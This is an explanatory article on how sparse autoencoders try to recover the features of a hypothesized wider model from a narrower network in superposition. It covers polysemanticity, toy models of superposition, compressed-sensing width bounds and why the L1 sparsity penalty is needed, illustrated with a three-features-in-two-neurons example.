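# Sparse autoencoders as a way to recover the features of a wider model from a narrower network

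## The narrow network and the wider model it may approximate

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a second network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. It is based on the hypothesis that a layer of such a network holds a lossy compression of a much wider layer in which each unit stands for one thing and few units are active at once. Researchers use the sparse autoencoder to try to undo this compression.

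### Neurons and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A layer has a fixed number n of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For a given input, the layer's n activations form its activation vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens and computes a new activation vector for each one.

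Some neurons fire for one recognizable property of the input, and researchers call them monosemantic. Inception v1, an image classifier, has neurons that detect curves, for example. Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Nobody could tell which of these four is present from that neuron's activity alone.

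*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that clean neurons seem to be rare in language models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites a result for GPT-2, an early language model with about 307,000 neurons. GPT-4 wrote short explanations of what these neurons respond to, and the explanation captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. The other 98% need not all be polysemantic, since some may follow no describable pattern and GPT-4 may have missed patterns that exist. Many neurons also seem to have a single meaning when one inspects only the inputs that activate them most, but respond more weakly to other things.

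The usual alternative to the neuron as the unit of analysis is a direction in the n-dimensional space. The best-known examples come from word embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as though gender were a fixed displacement. A single neuron is a special case, the direction that runs along one axis. If each property that the network represents has a direction of its own, the activation vector is a sum:

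x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, dᵢ is the feature direction of property i (a list of n numbers, scaled to length one), fᵢ is how active that property is on the current input, and b is a constant offset. For an academic citation in Korean, the sum would include the "Korean" and "citation" directions, each multiplied by its fᵢ, and most other terms would be zero.

Only this last step is linear. Deciding whether a text is a citation may take several layers of complicated computation, and the formula describes only how the answer is represented in the network. Elhage and colleagues expect this representation to be linear for a practical reason: the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron there can pick out a direction in one step, while a property stored nonlinearly would take more layers to extract. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a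 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses a possible exception. Some language models appear to arrange days and months in a circle within a two-dimensional plane, which a single direction with a single strength does not capture, although this interpretation of the evidence is contested.

### The wider model

A space with n axes has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more properties than it has neurons, some of their directions must overlap. This arrangement is called superposition, and the overlap causes interference. Suppose two directions of length one have an inner product of 0.1. When the first property is active at strength 5, a readout along the second direction gives 0.5, even if the second property is absent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats these false signals as the distortion that comes with extra capacity. Elhage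 and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate them if the properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Sparse properties seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with one another, and a nonlinear function such as the ReLU can remove the small interference that remains. They demonstrated the effect in very small networks trained on artificial data.

"Toy Models of Superposition" conjectures that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". On this view, we can imagine a much larger model that does the same thing as the observed network and has exactly the same features, but without the interference. One layer of this wider model has N neurons, where N is larger than n, the number of values in the observed layer. Each neuron stands for one feature, and only k of the N are active on any given input. Multiplying each active neuron's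 value by its feature direction and adding the results gives the n values in the observed layer. Recovering the wider layer means finding the N directions and then, for each input, which k neurons are active and how strongly.

Features are hard to define, and Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first was any function of the input, but this would count "cat plus car" as readily as "cat", and "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of features rather than a feature itself. The second was any property that humans understand, but this would exclude a chemical regularity that AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, might rely on and no chemist has yet named. They tentatively settled on the third, which defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Curves count as features under this definition because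 curve detectors appear repeatedly in capable vision models. They acknowledged that the definition is slightly circular, and it is circular here because the wider model's neurons define the features, while the wider model is itself defined as the one with a neuron for every feature.

They also guessed that a network with n neurons in superposition likely performs as well as a significantly larger monosemantic network with cn neurons, where c is greater than one, because rarer features pack more densely and many features of language are very rare. Language models store information about people who are mentioned less than once in a million tokens, for example. This is an informed judgement, but they did not measure the effect or estimate c. The comparison also counts neurons, when the real constraint on a network is computation. Standard architectures compute every neuron whether or not it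 fires, which on this account is why the observed network is narrow. If a machine could skip inactive neurons without extra computation, each polysemantic neuron could be split into dedicated neurons with no increase in total computation, and Elhage and colleagues doubt that superposition would still be the best arrangement.

Nobody has the wider model for any real language model, and its width N and list of features are unknown. Having it would be useful for checking methods meant to find features. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time trying to train networks without superposition. They made activity increasingly sparse, until only one neuron could be active at a time. This necessarily removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

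Bricken and colleagues explain the failure with a small calculation. Their example network has one neuron that either fires or stays silent, and the data has four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, because its loss is lower. They concluded that training on the standard language-modelling loss will generally produce networks that represent more features ambiguously rather than fewer features cleanly.

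This casts some doubt on the definition by size but does not refute it, because the definition imagines a network with as many neurons as it needs, and the one-neuron network has too few. In toy settings, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer obtained monosemantic networks by supplying plenty of neurons and changing the initialization and training, as they describe in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. The claim that width alone would sort a language model's features into separate neurons remains an assumption.

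Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether features are what a model fundamentally consists of or only a convenient description after the fact, though they lean slightly toward the first view because similar features turned up in different models. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) is more cautious. It says that methods such as sparse autoencoders find directions that humans can interpret, but that it is unclear how much evidence this provides for superposition.

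### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis that would explain it. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore does not establish that the network approximates a wider model.

Rotating feature directions can make neurons polysemantic without putting the features in superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with feature A along the first neuron's axis and feature B along the second's, so that each neuron has one meaning. If both directions are turned by 45 degrees, each neuron's value depends on both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and turning them back restores the original arrangement. Scherlis and colleagues mention this case in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). It is also why Shi and colleagues define superposition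 in terms of directions rather than neurons. Under the definition they adopt, a set of features is in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps with that of some other feature in the set, and if a single decoding procedure can recover all their values to within a chosen tolerance.

The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the axes special and creates some pressure for training to line features up with neurons. (Word embeddings have no such function, so their axes mean nothing in particular.) According to the LessWrong post, this pressure weakens when features are sparse. Misalignment does harm mainly on inputs where two features occur together, and if such inputs are rare, noise in training can swamp the pressure to correct it.

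Polysemanticity can also arise by chance at initialization. A network starts training from random weights, so two features may both begin closest to the same neuron. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied this in networks with at least as many neurons as features, where every feature could have had its own neuron, and called the result incidental polysemanticity. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarizes the mathematical finding that random initialization makes a constant fraction of features collide, even when neurons outnumber features. Shi and colleagues add that noise or a sparsity penalty during training can then keep the collided features together. Lecomte and colleagues proved this for simplified models and observed it in trained ones.

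Neurons can mix variables without superposition when the calculation itself calls for it. For example, a network can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Someone who tests its neurons by varying x and y one at a time will find neurons that respond to both and may call them polysemantic, but the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. The LessWrong post that gives this example concedes that polysemanticity without superposition has not been concretely demonstrated in a real network, and says that superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity people observe.

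The distinction matters in practice because a method needs to return more directions than there are neurons only if N exceeds n. If the features were only rotated relative to the neurons, n directions would describe the layer completely, and the task would be to find the right axes. Older tools such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, return at most n directions.

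### The sparse autoencoder and its ancestry

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An ordinary autoencoder narrows in the middle. It might compress 512 numbers into 50 and then rebuild the 512, which forces it to find a compact summary. A sparse autoencoder usually widens instead. Its encoder computes weighted sums of the observed layer's n activations and applies a ReLU or a similar function to produce m hidden units called latents, where m is larger than n. Its decoder multiplies each latent's value by a learned direction over the n neurons and adds the results to approximate the original activation vector. This has the same form as the sum of feature directions above, with latents in place of features. The m learned directions form the dictionary. Training favors accurate reconstruction and also keeps most latents at zero on any given input. This sparsity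 constrains the autoencoder, as the narrow middle does in an ordinary one. Ideally, each latent would behave like one neuron of the wider model, but the autoencoder is trained only on activation vectors, so researchers have to check separately whether its latents match features.

Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field (1996) developed, describes each item of data as a combination of a few elements from a learned dictionary. Neuroscientists usually take neurons to be the sparse code for the outside world, as Elhage and colleagues remark, while interpretability researchers look for a sparse code behind the neurons. Arora and colleagues (2018) did something similar with word embeddings. They proved that, under a mathematical model of how text arises, the vector of a word with several senses is approximately a weighted sum of one vector per sense, with more frequent senses weighted more heavily.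 They used sparse coding to recover the sense vectors. Their work is the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues know of.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed ways to deal with superposition, including training networks without it, applying sparse coding to a finished network, and combining the two. They expected sparse coding to be a major engineering problem, because for a truly large model it would mean factoring a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into something perhaps a thousand times larger. Soon afterwards, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, researchers at the AI company Conjecture, tried a very simple method, an autoencoder with a single hidden layer and a sparsity penalty, on artificial activations built from known directions. It recovered the directions, which slightly surprised them.

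Two groups then applied the method to language models in 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues presented superposition as a hypothesized cause of polysemanticity and trained sparse autoencoders to find the feature directions. Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They also tried classical sparse-coding algorithms, but preferred the autoencoder partly because it could handle 8 billion activation vectors. They worried, too, that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail.

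## How much of the wider model survives in n neurons

No autoencoder can recover information that the activations do not contain. Before training one, it is worth asking whether n activations determine the N feature values of the wider layer. To isolate this question, assume that someone has supplied all N feature directions and that only the feature values are unknown. (Learning the directions as well is a harder problem.)

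*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) places three conditions on the sum of feature directions: no feature value is negative, at most k are nonzero, and the matrix whose columns are the directions is "well-behaved". A decoder is any procedure that takes the activation vector and returns a value for every feature. Its success depends on the directions, which features are active together, and how much computation it may use.

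### Three features in two neurons

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, 0.866), d₃ = (−1/2, −0.866)

Shi and colleagues analyse this arrangement. Any two of the directions have an inner product of −1/2, and the feature values are zero or positive. A simple decoder takes the inner product of the activation vector with each direction and then applies a ReLU. The results below assume that every active feature has the value 1.

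| Active features | Activation vector | Inner products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, 0.866) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

With one active feature, the readout is exact at any strength because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. With two active features, each lowers the other's readout to half its true value. With all three active, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. No decoder can distinguish these two cases, because its input is the same in both.

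These failures may be rare. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active on 13.5% of inputs and none on 85.7%. Two or more are active on only 0.725%, and all three on one input in 8,000. If each feature were active half the time, the same decoder would fail on half of all inputs.

The failure with two active features is also avoidable. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number s to all three feature values leaves the activation vector unchanged. Only values of the form (1 + s, 1 + s, s) therefore produce (1/2, 0.866). Since no value may be negative, s must be at least zero, and any s above zero makes all three features active. The sparsest solution is (1, 1, 0), which is correct. The same argument works for any two active features at any strengths. The readout failed because a ReLU is too simple to extract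 the right answer from the activations, not because the activations lacked it.

The ban on negative values is essential here. If they were allowed, s = −1 would give (0, 0, −1), which has one nonzero value instead of two and a smaller L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) than (1, 1, 0), 1 instead of 2. A decoder that minimizes the L1 norm would then return (0, 0, −1) and detect a feature that is absent. A sparse autoencoder with a ReLU avoids this particular mistake because its latents cannot be negative.

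Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which two on-or-off features share a single neuron. One adds 1 to the neuron's activation and the other subtracts 1, so the activation is f₁ − f₂. The best linear prediction of either feature from the activation explains half of the feature's variance, however rare the features are. Applying one ReLU to the activation and another to its negative explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, where p is the probability that a feature is active. At p = 0.05, this is about 95%. A linear probe (a linear readout trained to detect one named property) can therefore do badly on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly.

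Sharing the neuron also gives a lower expected error than using it for one feature. If the neuron carries only f₁ and the decoder always outputs zero for f₂, the expected squared error is p, or 0.05 here. The shared neuron fails only when both features are on, and its expected squared error is 2p², or 0.005. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

### What small networks learn to store

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would find such arrangements by themselves. Their toy model starts from an artificial wider layer of N feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list f into n numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

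x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + c)

W is an n × N weight matrix whose column wᵢ is the direction for feature i. Training can change both the lengths and the angles of these columns. The network reads features with the transpose Wᵀ, so it reads each feature along the same direction in which it stored it. The vector c holds one trainable bias per feature. The loss is the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by an importance Iᵢ. This is an ordinary, narrowing autoencoder, and the experimenters know its wide layer.

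With five features of unequal importance and two neurons, the network stored more features as sparsity increased. When every feature was always active, it stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features and 5 neurons, and with 80 features and 20 neurons, behaved similarly. When Elhage and colleagues removed the ReLU from the output, the network stored only the n most important features at every level of sparsity.

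They explain the difference by adapting an earlier analysis of linear networks. Without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and it falls as more columns reach length one. Toy Models of Superposition calls this gain the feature benefit. The second sum is interference, and it grows with every overlap, whether positive or negative. For three equally important features in two neurons, storing two perpendicular features and dropping the third gives a loss of 1. The triangle of the worked example gives a loss of 1.5, since it has six ordered pairs that each contribute 1/4. Shortening its three directions lowers the loss to 1 at best, which only matches the perpendicular arrangement. In the linear model, superposition therefore never achieves a lower loss than storing perpendicular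 features and dropping the rest.

The ReLU changes the second sum. Elhage and colleagues group the inputs by how many features are active, and when features are very sparse, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss. On inputs with one active feature, a negative overlap adds no loss, so the triangle's loss there drops from 1.5 to zero. A negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap, although it also lowers the readout of features that are present. The pentagon needs this correction because neighbouring directions have an inner product of about 0.31. The remaining loss comes from features that occur together, and it shrinks quickly as features become rarer.

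A network can switch abruptly from one arrangement of features to another. Elhage and colleagues studied two features and one neuron, varying how often the features were active and how important the second was relative to the first. The network either ignored the second feature, gave it the whole neuron and dropped the first, or stored both as an antipodal pair. The researchers calculated the loss for each solution and showed that the boundaries between them are sharp because the best solution switches where two loss curves cross.

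Two comments published with the paper qualify this picture. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found that the weights change smoothly in part of the diagram. He also found another regime, in which both features are common and important. There, the neuron stores them with nearly equal weights of the same sign, so it carries little more than their sum. Researchers at Redwood Research found that the diagram looks quite different with other activation functions.

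The largest of these experiments on shared directions used 400 equally important features and 30 neurons. Elhage and colleagues divided the number of neurons by the approximate number of features the network stored. This ratio fell as sparsity rose, but it stayed level for long stretches at 1 and 1/2. At 1/2, the features form antipodal pairs, so 30 neurons hold about 60 features.

To see how individual features share the space, they also measured each one's dimensionality:

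Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Each feature in the triangle has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. The measured values clustered at fractions such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, antipodal pairs and pentagons. The network had split its 30-dimensional space into small perpendicular subspaces, each holding a few features, and features in different subspaces did not interfere.

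Elhage and colleagues warn that some of this structure seems "too elegant to be true" and may be partly specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues note that a related model with a quadratic loss tends to form one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model forms small polytopes. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse, but they are weaker evidence about the geometry of features in a language model, where features differ in frequency and importance and often depend on one another.

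### How many neurons are enough

If the overlap between any two directions is kept below a fixed limit, the number of nearly perpendicular directions in an n-dimensional space can grow exponentially with n. This number alone does not determine how many features a layer can hold, because several features are active at once and their interference adds up.

Compressed sensing studies how to recover a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Here, each neuron is a measurement. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) restate the field's classical result in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. For some matrix with n on the order of k log(N/k), a decoder called basis pursuit exactly recovers every list with at most k nonzero values. Basis pursuit picks the list with the smallest L1 norm from all those that would produce the observed activations. For k = 20 and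 N = 100,000, k log(N/k) is about 170 with natural logarithms. The theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant, so 170 gives the scale, but that many neurons may not be enough.

The guarantee applies only to some matrices. The usual condition is restricted isometry, which requires the matrix to roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. If two different lists, each with k nonzero values, produced the same activations, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero values and the matrix would send it to zero. A matrix that roughly preserves the length of such vectors cannot do this, so different lists with k nonzero values must produce different activations.

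The triangle fails the condition for k = 2. It sends (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) to the same point because it sends their difference, (1, 1, 1), to zero, which is why signed L1 minimization went wrong. The triangle's three directions are spread as evenly as possible in a plane, so even spacing is not enough to satisfy the condition. Suitable random matrices in higher dimensions do satisfy it.

Elhage and colleagues apply a known result to their toy model to show a matching lower bound on n. If the model recovers all k-sparse inputs accurately and W satisfies restricted isometry, then n must be at least on the order of k log(N/k), however well the model is trained.

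Basis pursuit solves a new optimization problem for every input, which takes much more computation than one layer of a neural network performs. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how wide the network must be if the decoder is a single linear map, with one fixed list of n weights for each feature. They require every readout to be within ε of the true value for every list of feature values with at most k nonzero entries, all between −1 and 1. A width on the order of k² log N is sufficient at a fixed tolerance ε, and a width on the order of (k²/log k) log(N/k) is necessary, so the required width grows nearly quadratically with k.

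The square comes from the worst case, in which all k active features shift a readout in the same direction. Their total interference then stays below ε only if each contributes less than about ε/k. Overlaps between random directions are typically around 1/√n, so n has to grow like k²/ε². The harder part of the proof shows that no better arrangement of directions avoids this. If n is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one disturbs the readout of the other by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that 2k features each disturb the same readout by more than ε/k. At least k of them shift it in the same direction, so the error exceeds ε when those k are active together.

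The lower bound holds only when ε is larger than √5 · k^(3/2)/√N, which is about 0.63 for k = 20 and N = 100,000, a loose tolerance. For features that are only on or off, where the decoder only has to decide whether each feature is present, Garg and colleagues prove a bound of the same form whenever k is below √N, about 316 in this case. This version also covers a readout followed by a bias and a ReLU, because these amount to a threshold on a linear readout. In the worst case, the ReLU therefore reduces the required width by at most the gap between the two bounds. This is compatible with the toy model, where the ReLU helped because training minimized the average error and so allowed rare failures.

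The readout weights for a feature need not point along that feature's direction. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy" whose directions overlap. If the "cat" readout is perpendicular to the "happy" direction, and the "happy" readout is perpendicular to the "cat" direction, both readings are exact. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's readout and another feature's direction. A sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder can likewise assign different vectors to the same latent without either being wrong.

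Demanding success on every combination of k features may be too strict for a network that meets only some of them. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers one fixed set of active features and random directions, and asks how often a linear readout fails. Interference from different features now has random signs and partly cancels, so it grows like √(k/n) rather than k/√n. Without noise, the following width is sufficient:

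n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ)

The readouts of all N features then stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For k = 20, N = 100,000, a tolerance of 1/2 and a failure rate of 1%, this gives about 2,700 neurons. Garg and colleagues' construction must work for every combination, and its constants give about 74,000 neurons for the same k, N and tolerance, which is not much narrower than the wider layer. Both widths are sufficient, and a better construction might need fewer neurons, but the comparison shows how many more neurons a worst-case guarantee can take.

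Vompa checked the calculation on simulated features, with k from 2 to 24 and 40,000 trials for every combination of settings. A Gaussian approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare. But these simulations used random directions, and the directions in a language model are related to what the features mean. For example, Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" often occur together and may have similar directions. The overlap then helps, since each feature is evidence for the other, but it becomes a problem when a text is about Christmas in July.

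### Exponentially many features, or a number proportional to n

The number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n in some accounts and in proportion to n in others. Both are correct, because the accounts hold different quantities fixed.

If k stays at 20 while N grows, k log(N/k) is about 170 for 100,000 features and about 260 for 10 million. A hundredfold increase in features requires only about 50% more neurons, so N can grow exponentially with n. This is also true of a fixed linear readout, though at a much larger width.

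If k stays fixed, each feature becomes rarer as more are added. Elhage and colleagues instead give each feature a fixed probability p of being active, so k is about pN and grows with N. The required width is then proportional to N · p · log(1/p), so the number of features is proportional to the number of neurons. In the example above, 20 active features out of 100,000 correspond to p = 0.0002. With 10 million features at that probability, 2,000 would be active at once, and the expression would rise a hundredfold to about 17,000. In the toy model, doubling the number of neurons also doubled the number of features stored.

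Sparsity still has a large effect on the proportion. Ignoring the unspecified constant, the formula allows about 7 features per neuron at p = 0.05 and about 145 at p = 0.001. Language probably lies between the two cases. If its features were added in order from common to rare, k would grow more slowly than N, though nobody has measured by how much.

All these bounds assume that the layer stores features as a sum of directions. With unlimited numerical precision, a single neuron could hold any number of values, for example by storing one in its leading digits and another in the digits after them. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks do this widely. Vompa points out that a slight error in reading such a code can completely change the result, whereas a slight error in a sum of directions changes the recovered values only slightly.

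### Lost for good, or only hard to read

Some of the wider model's features may not be represented in the n neurons at all. If training leaves out a feature, its column in W has length zero, so its value doesn't affect the activations. In the experiment with 400 features, about 340 are left out on the level stretch at 1/2. Elhage and colleagues expect the least useful features to be left out first, so the missing features of a real wider model would mostly be rare or contribute little to predictions.

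Features can also merge. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two neurons on three pairs of features. The two features in a pair were always active on the same inputs, but at unrelated strengths. When the features were very sparse, the network stored all six separately, in a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. When the features were more common, each pair collapsed onto a single direction. The activations then carried only the sum of the two strengths, so even someone who knew W exactly could find the merged direction but not separate it into the original two features.

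Collisions lose information only on particular inputs. In the triangle, strengths of 5, 3 and 2 produce the same activations as 3, 1 and 0, so the amount common to all three is lost. A network can make these losses rarer by separating features that tend to occur together. In a larger toy model with two sets of correlated features, Elhage and colleagues found that directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, even though the model as a whole was in superposition. The overlap was mostly between features that rarely occurred together.

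Other features are still in the activations and only look absent. Suppose features 1 and 2 of the triangle are active at strengths of 1 and 0.3. The ReLU readout returns 0.85 and 0, so feature 2 seems to be missing. A decoder that works in steps, such as orthogonal matching pursuit, can find it. This algorithm takes the feature with the strongest readout, subtracts its contribution, and looks for another feature in what remains. Once feature 1 is removed, the readout of feature 2 becomes positive. The algorithm then solves for the two strengths together and gets exactly 1 and 0.3, provided that it accepts only positive values.

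Vompa argues that the observed network could store and use features that are packed too densely for a sparse autoencoder to read. A standard encoder makes one linear pass and applies a simple nonlinear function, so it faces the limits of a linear readout. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has many layers and can in principle carry out the repeated steps of a stronger decoder. This argument is about what transformers can do, and is not direct evidence that trained ones do it.

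The favourable bounds also require the directions to have properties that training may not give them. Shi and colleagues point out that applying a sparse-recovery guarantee to a trained network requires checking that its directions satisfy the relevant condition. The directions in a language model are still unknown, so this cannot yet be checked.

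## Why a wider autoencoder needs a sparsity constraint

In practice, the feature directions are unknown, so the autoencoder has to learn them from activation vectors. Having more latents than the layer has neurons is not enough, because an autoencoder with 2n latents can reproduce all n activations perfectly without learning anything about the features.

The construction uses two latents per neuron. For neuron i, one latent takes the value ReLU(xᵢ) and the other ReLU(−xᵢ). The first latent's decoder direction points along the neuron's axis, and the second's points the opposite way. An activation of −3 becomes the pair 0 and 3, which the decoder turns back into −3. The reconstruction is exact for every activation vector, even random noise, but each latent is as polysemantic as its neuron. If the activations have just passed through a ReLU, they are never negative, so one latent per neuron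 is enough. Any extra latents can stay at zero.

Any set of n perpendicular axes allows reconstruction as good as the neurons' own axes do, so minimizing reconstruction error alone does not favor the true directions. Bricken and colleagues stress that even someone with the right dictionary would need sparsity to determine the latent values.

### The L1 penalty

The standard remedy adds a cost for activity to the training loss:

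x̂ = b + Σⱼ zⱼvⱼ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|, with ‖vⱼ‖ = 1 for every j

Here zⱼ is the value of latent j, vⱼ is its direction in the dictionary, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty on the latents' activity, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error.

The goal is a low L0, the number of active latents, but L0 is hard to minimize directly. It gives training no useful gradient, because changing a latent from 0.7 to 0.6 leaves the count the same. Finding the sparsest exact code is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the L1 norm as the classical convex replacement for L0. With an L1 penalty, a convex loss and a fixed dictionary, any local minimum over the latent values is also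 a global minimum. This guarantee is lost when training also changes the dictionary.

The L1 penalty sets latents to exactly zero because its slope is constant. Lowering a latent from 0.1 to zero reduces the penalty by as much as lowering it from 5.1 to 5. A penalty on squares would become too weak near zero to push latents all the way to zero. For a single feature of value a and a latent z, the loss (a − z)² + λz² is lowest at z = a/(1 + λ), which is smaller than a but never zero.

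Each vⱼ has a fixed length because the penalty could otherwise be reduced without making any latent inactive. Halving every latent and doubling the length of every dictionary direction leaves the products zⱼvⱼ, and therefore the reconstruction, unchanged, but it halves the penalty. Repeating this would bring the penalty as close to zero as desired. With all directions fixed at length one, a latent can shrink only if the reconstruction gets worse. Another solution is to multiply each latent by the length of its direction inside the penalty, so that the rescaling no longer changes the penalty.

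### When the true dictionary is cheaper

The triangle of three features in two neurons shows what the penalty rewards. Suppose that every active feature has the value 1, and compare the copying dictionary, which has four latents here, with the true one, which has three. To set reconstruction error aside, assume exact coding: the latents take the cheapest values that reproduce the activation vector. (A one-pass encoder could not find these values for every pair, so this is a comparison of dictionaries, not of trained autoencoders.)

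| Active features | Activation vector | L1 norm, copying dictionary | L1 norm, true dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−1/2, 0.866) | 1.366 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1/2, −0.866) | 1.366 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, 0.866) | 1.366 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | (1/2, −0.866) | 1.366 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 2 |

When one feature is active, the average sparsity penalty is 1.244 for the copying dictionary and 1 for the true one. When two are active, the copying dictionary's average penalty is still 1.244, but the true dictionary's is 2. When all three features are active, or none, the activation vector is zero and so is the penalty for both dictionaries.

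If each feature is active independently with probability p, single features and pairs occur in the ratio (1 − p) to p. On these inputs, the true dictionary has an average L1 penalty of (1 − p) + 2p, or 1 + p, which is lower than the penalty for copying only if p is below 0.244. If the features are more common than that, the neurons' own axes give a lower L1 penalty than the directions that generated the data.

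Counting active latents (L0) gives a higher limit on p. The copying dictionary uses one latent on two of the six inputs in the table and two on the other four, so it averages 5/3 on both singles and pairs. The true dictionary therefore has the lower average L0 whenever p is below 2/3. L1 is a proxy for L0, but the dictionary with the lower L1 can have the higher L0.

The L1 penalty for copying the neuron activations grows much larger as the number of neurons increases. A random direction of length one in a layer of 512 neurons has an L1 norm of about 18, so copying a single feature incurs about 18 times the penalty of coding it with its own latent. If k such features are active at value 1 and nearly perpendicular, the penalty is about 18√k for copying and k for the true dictionary. The true dictionary has the smaller penalty until roughly 326 features are active at once, so the penalty easily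 rules out copying when features are sparse and the layer is wide.

### Latents for combinations of features

Some dictionaries are also sparser than the true one. Suppose we add three latents to the triangle, one for each pair of features. The direction for features 1 and 2 is d₁ + d₂, or (1/2, 0.866), which has length one. When both features are active, this one latent at a value of 1 replaces two, and the penalty falls from 2 to 1. All six inputs in the table now have a penalty of 1, so the enlarged dictionary has a lower penalty than the true one for any p strictly between 0 and 1, and this also holds under L0. At p = 1, the activation vector is always zero.

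The features in this calculation are independent by construction, and a latent that fires for "1 and 2" does not correspond to any neuron of the wider model, so the sparser description of the activations is the wrong one. The pair latent also lowers the sparsity penalty when the features have different strengths. If feature 1 has the value 1 and feature 2 the value 0.5, the pair latent at 0.5 and the latent for feature 1 at 0.5 give a total penalty of 1, compared with 1.5 for the true dictionary.

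With unlimited latents, this preference would lead to a lookup table with a separate latent for every activation vector. Since every direction has length one, the L1 norm of an exact code is at least the length of the activation vector (ignoring the constant b). The lookup table reaches that minimum and uses only one latent per vector.

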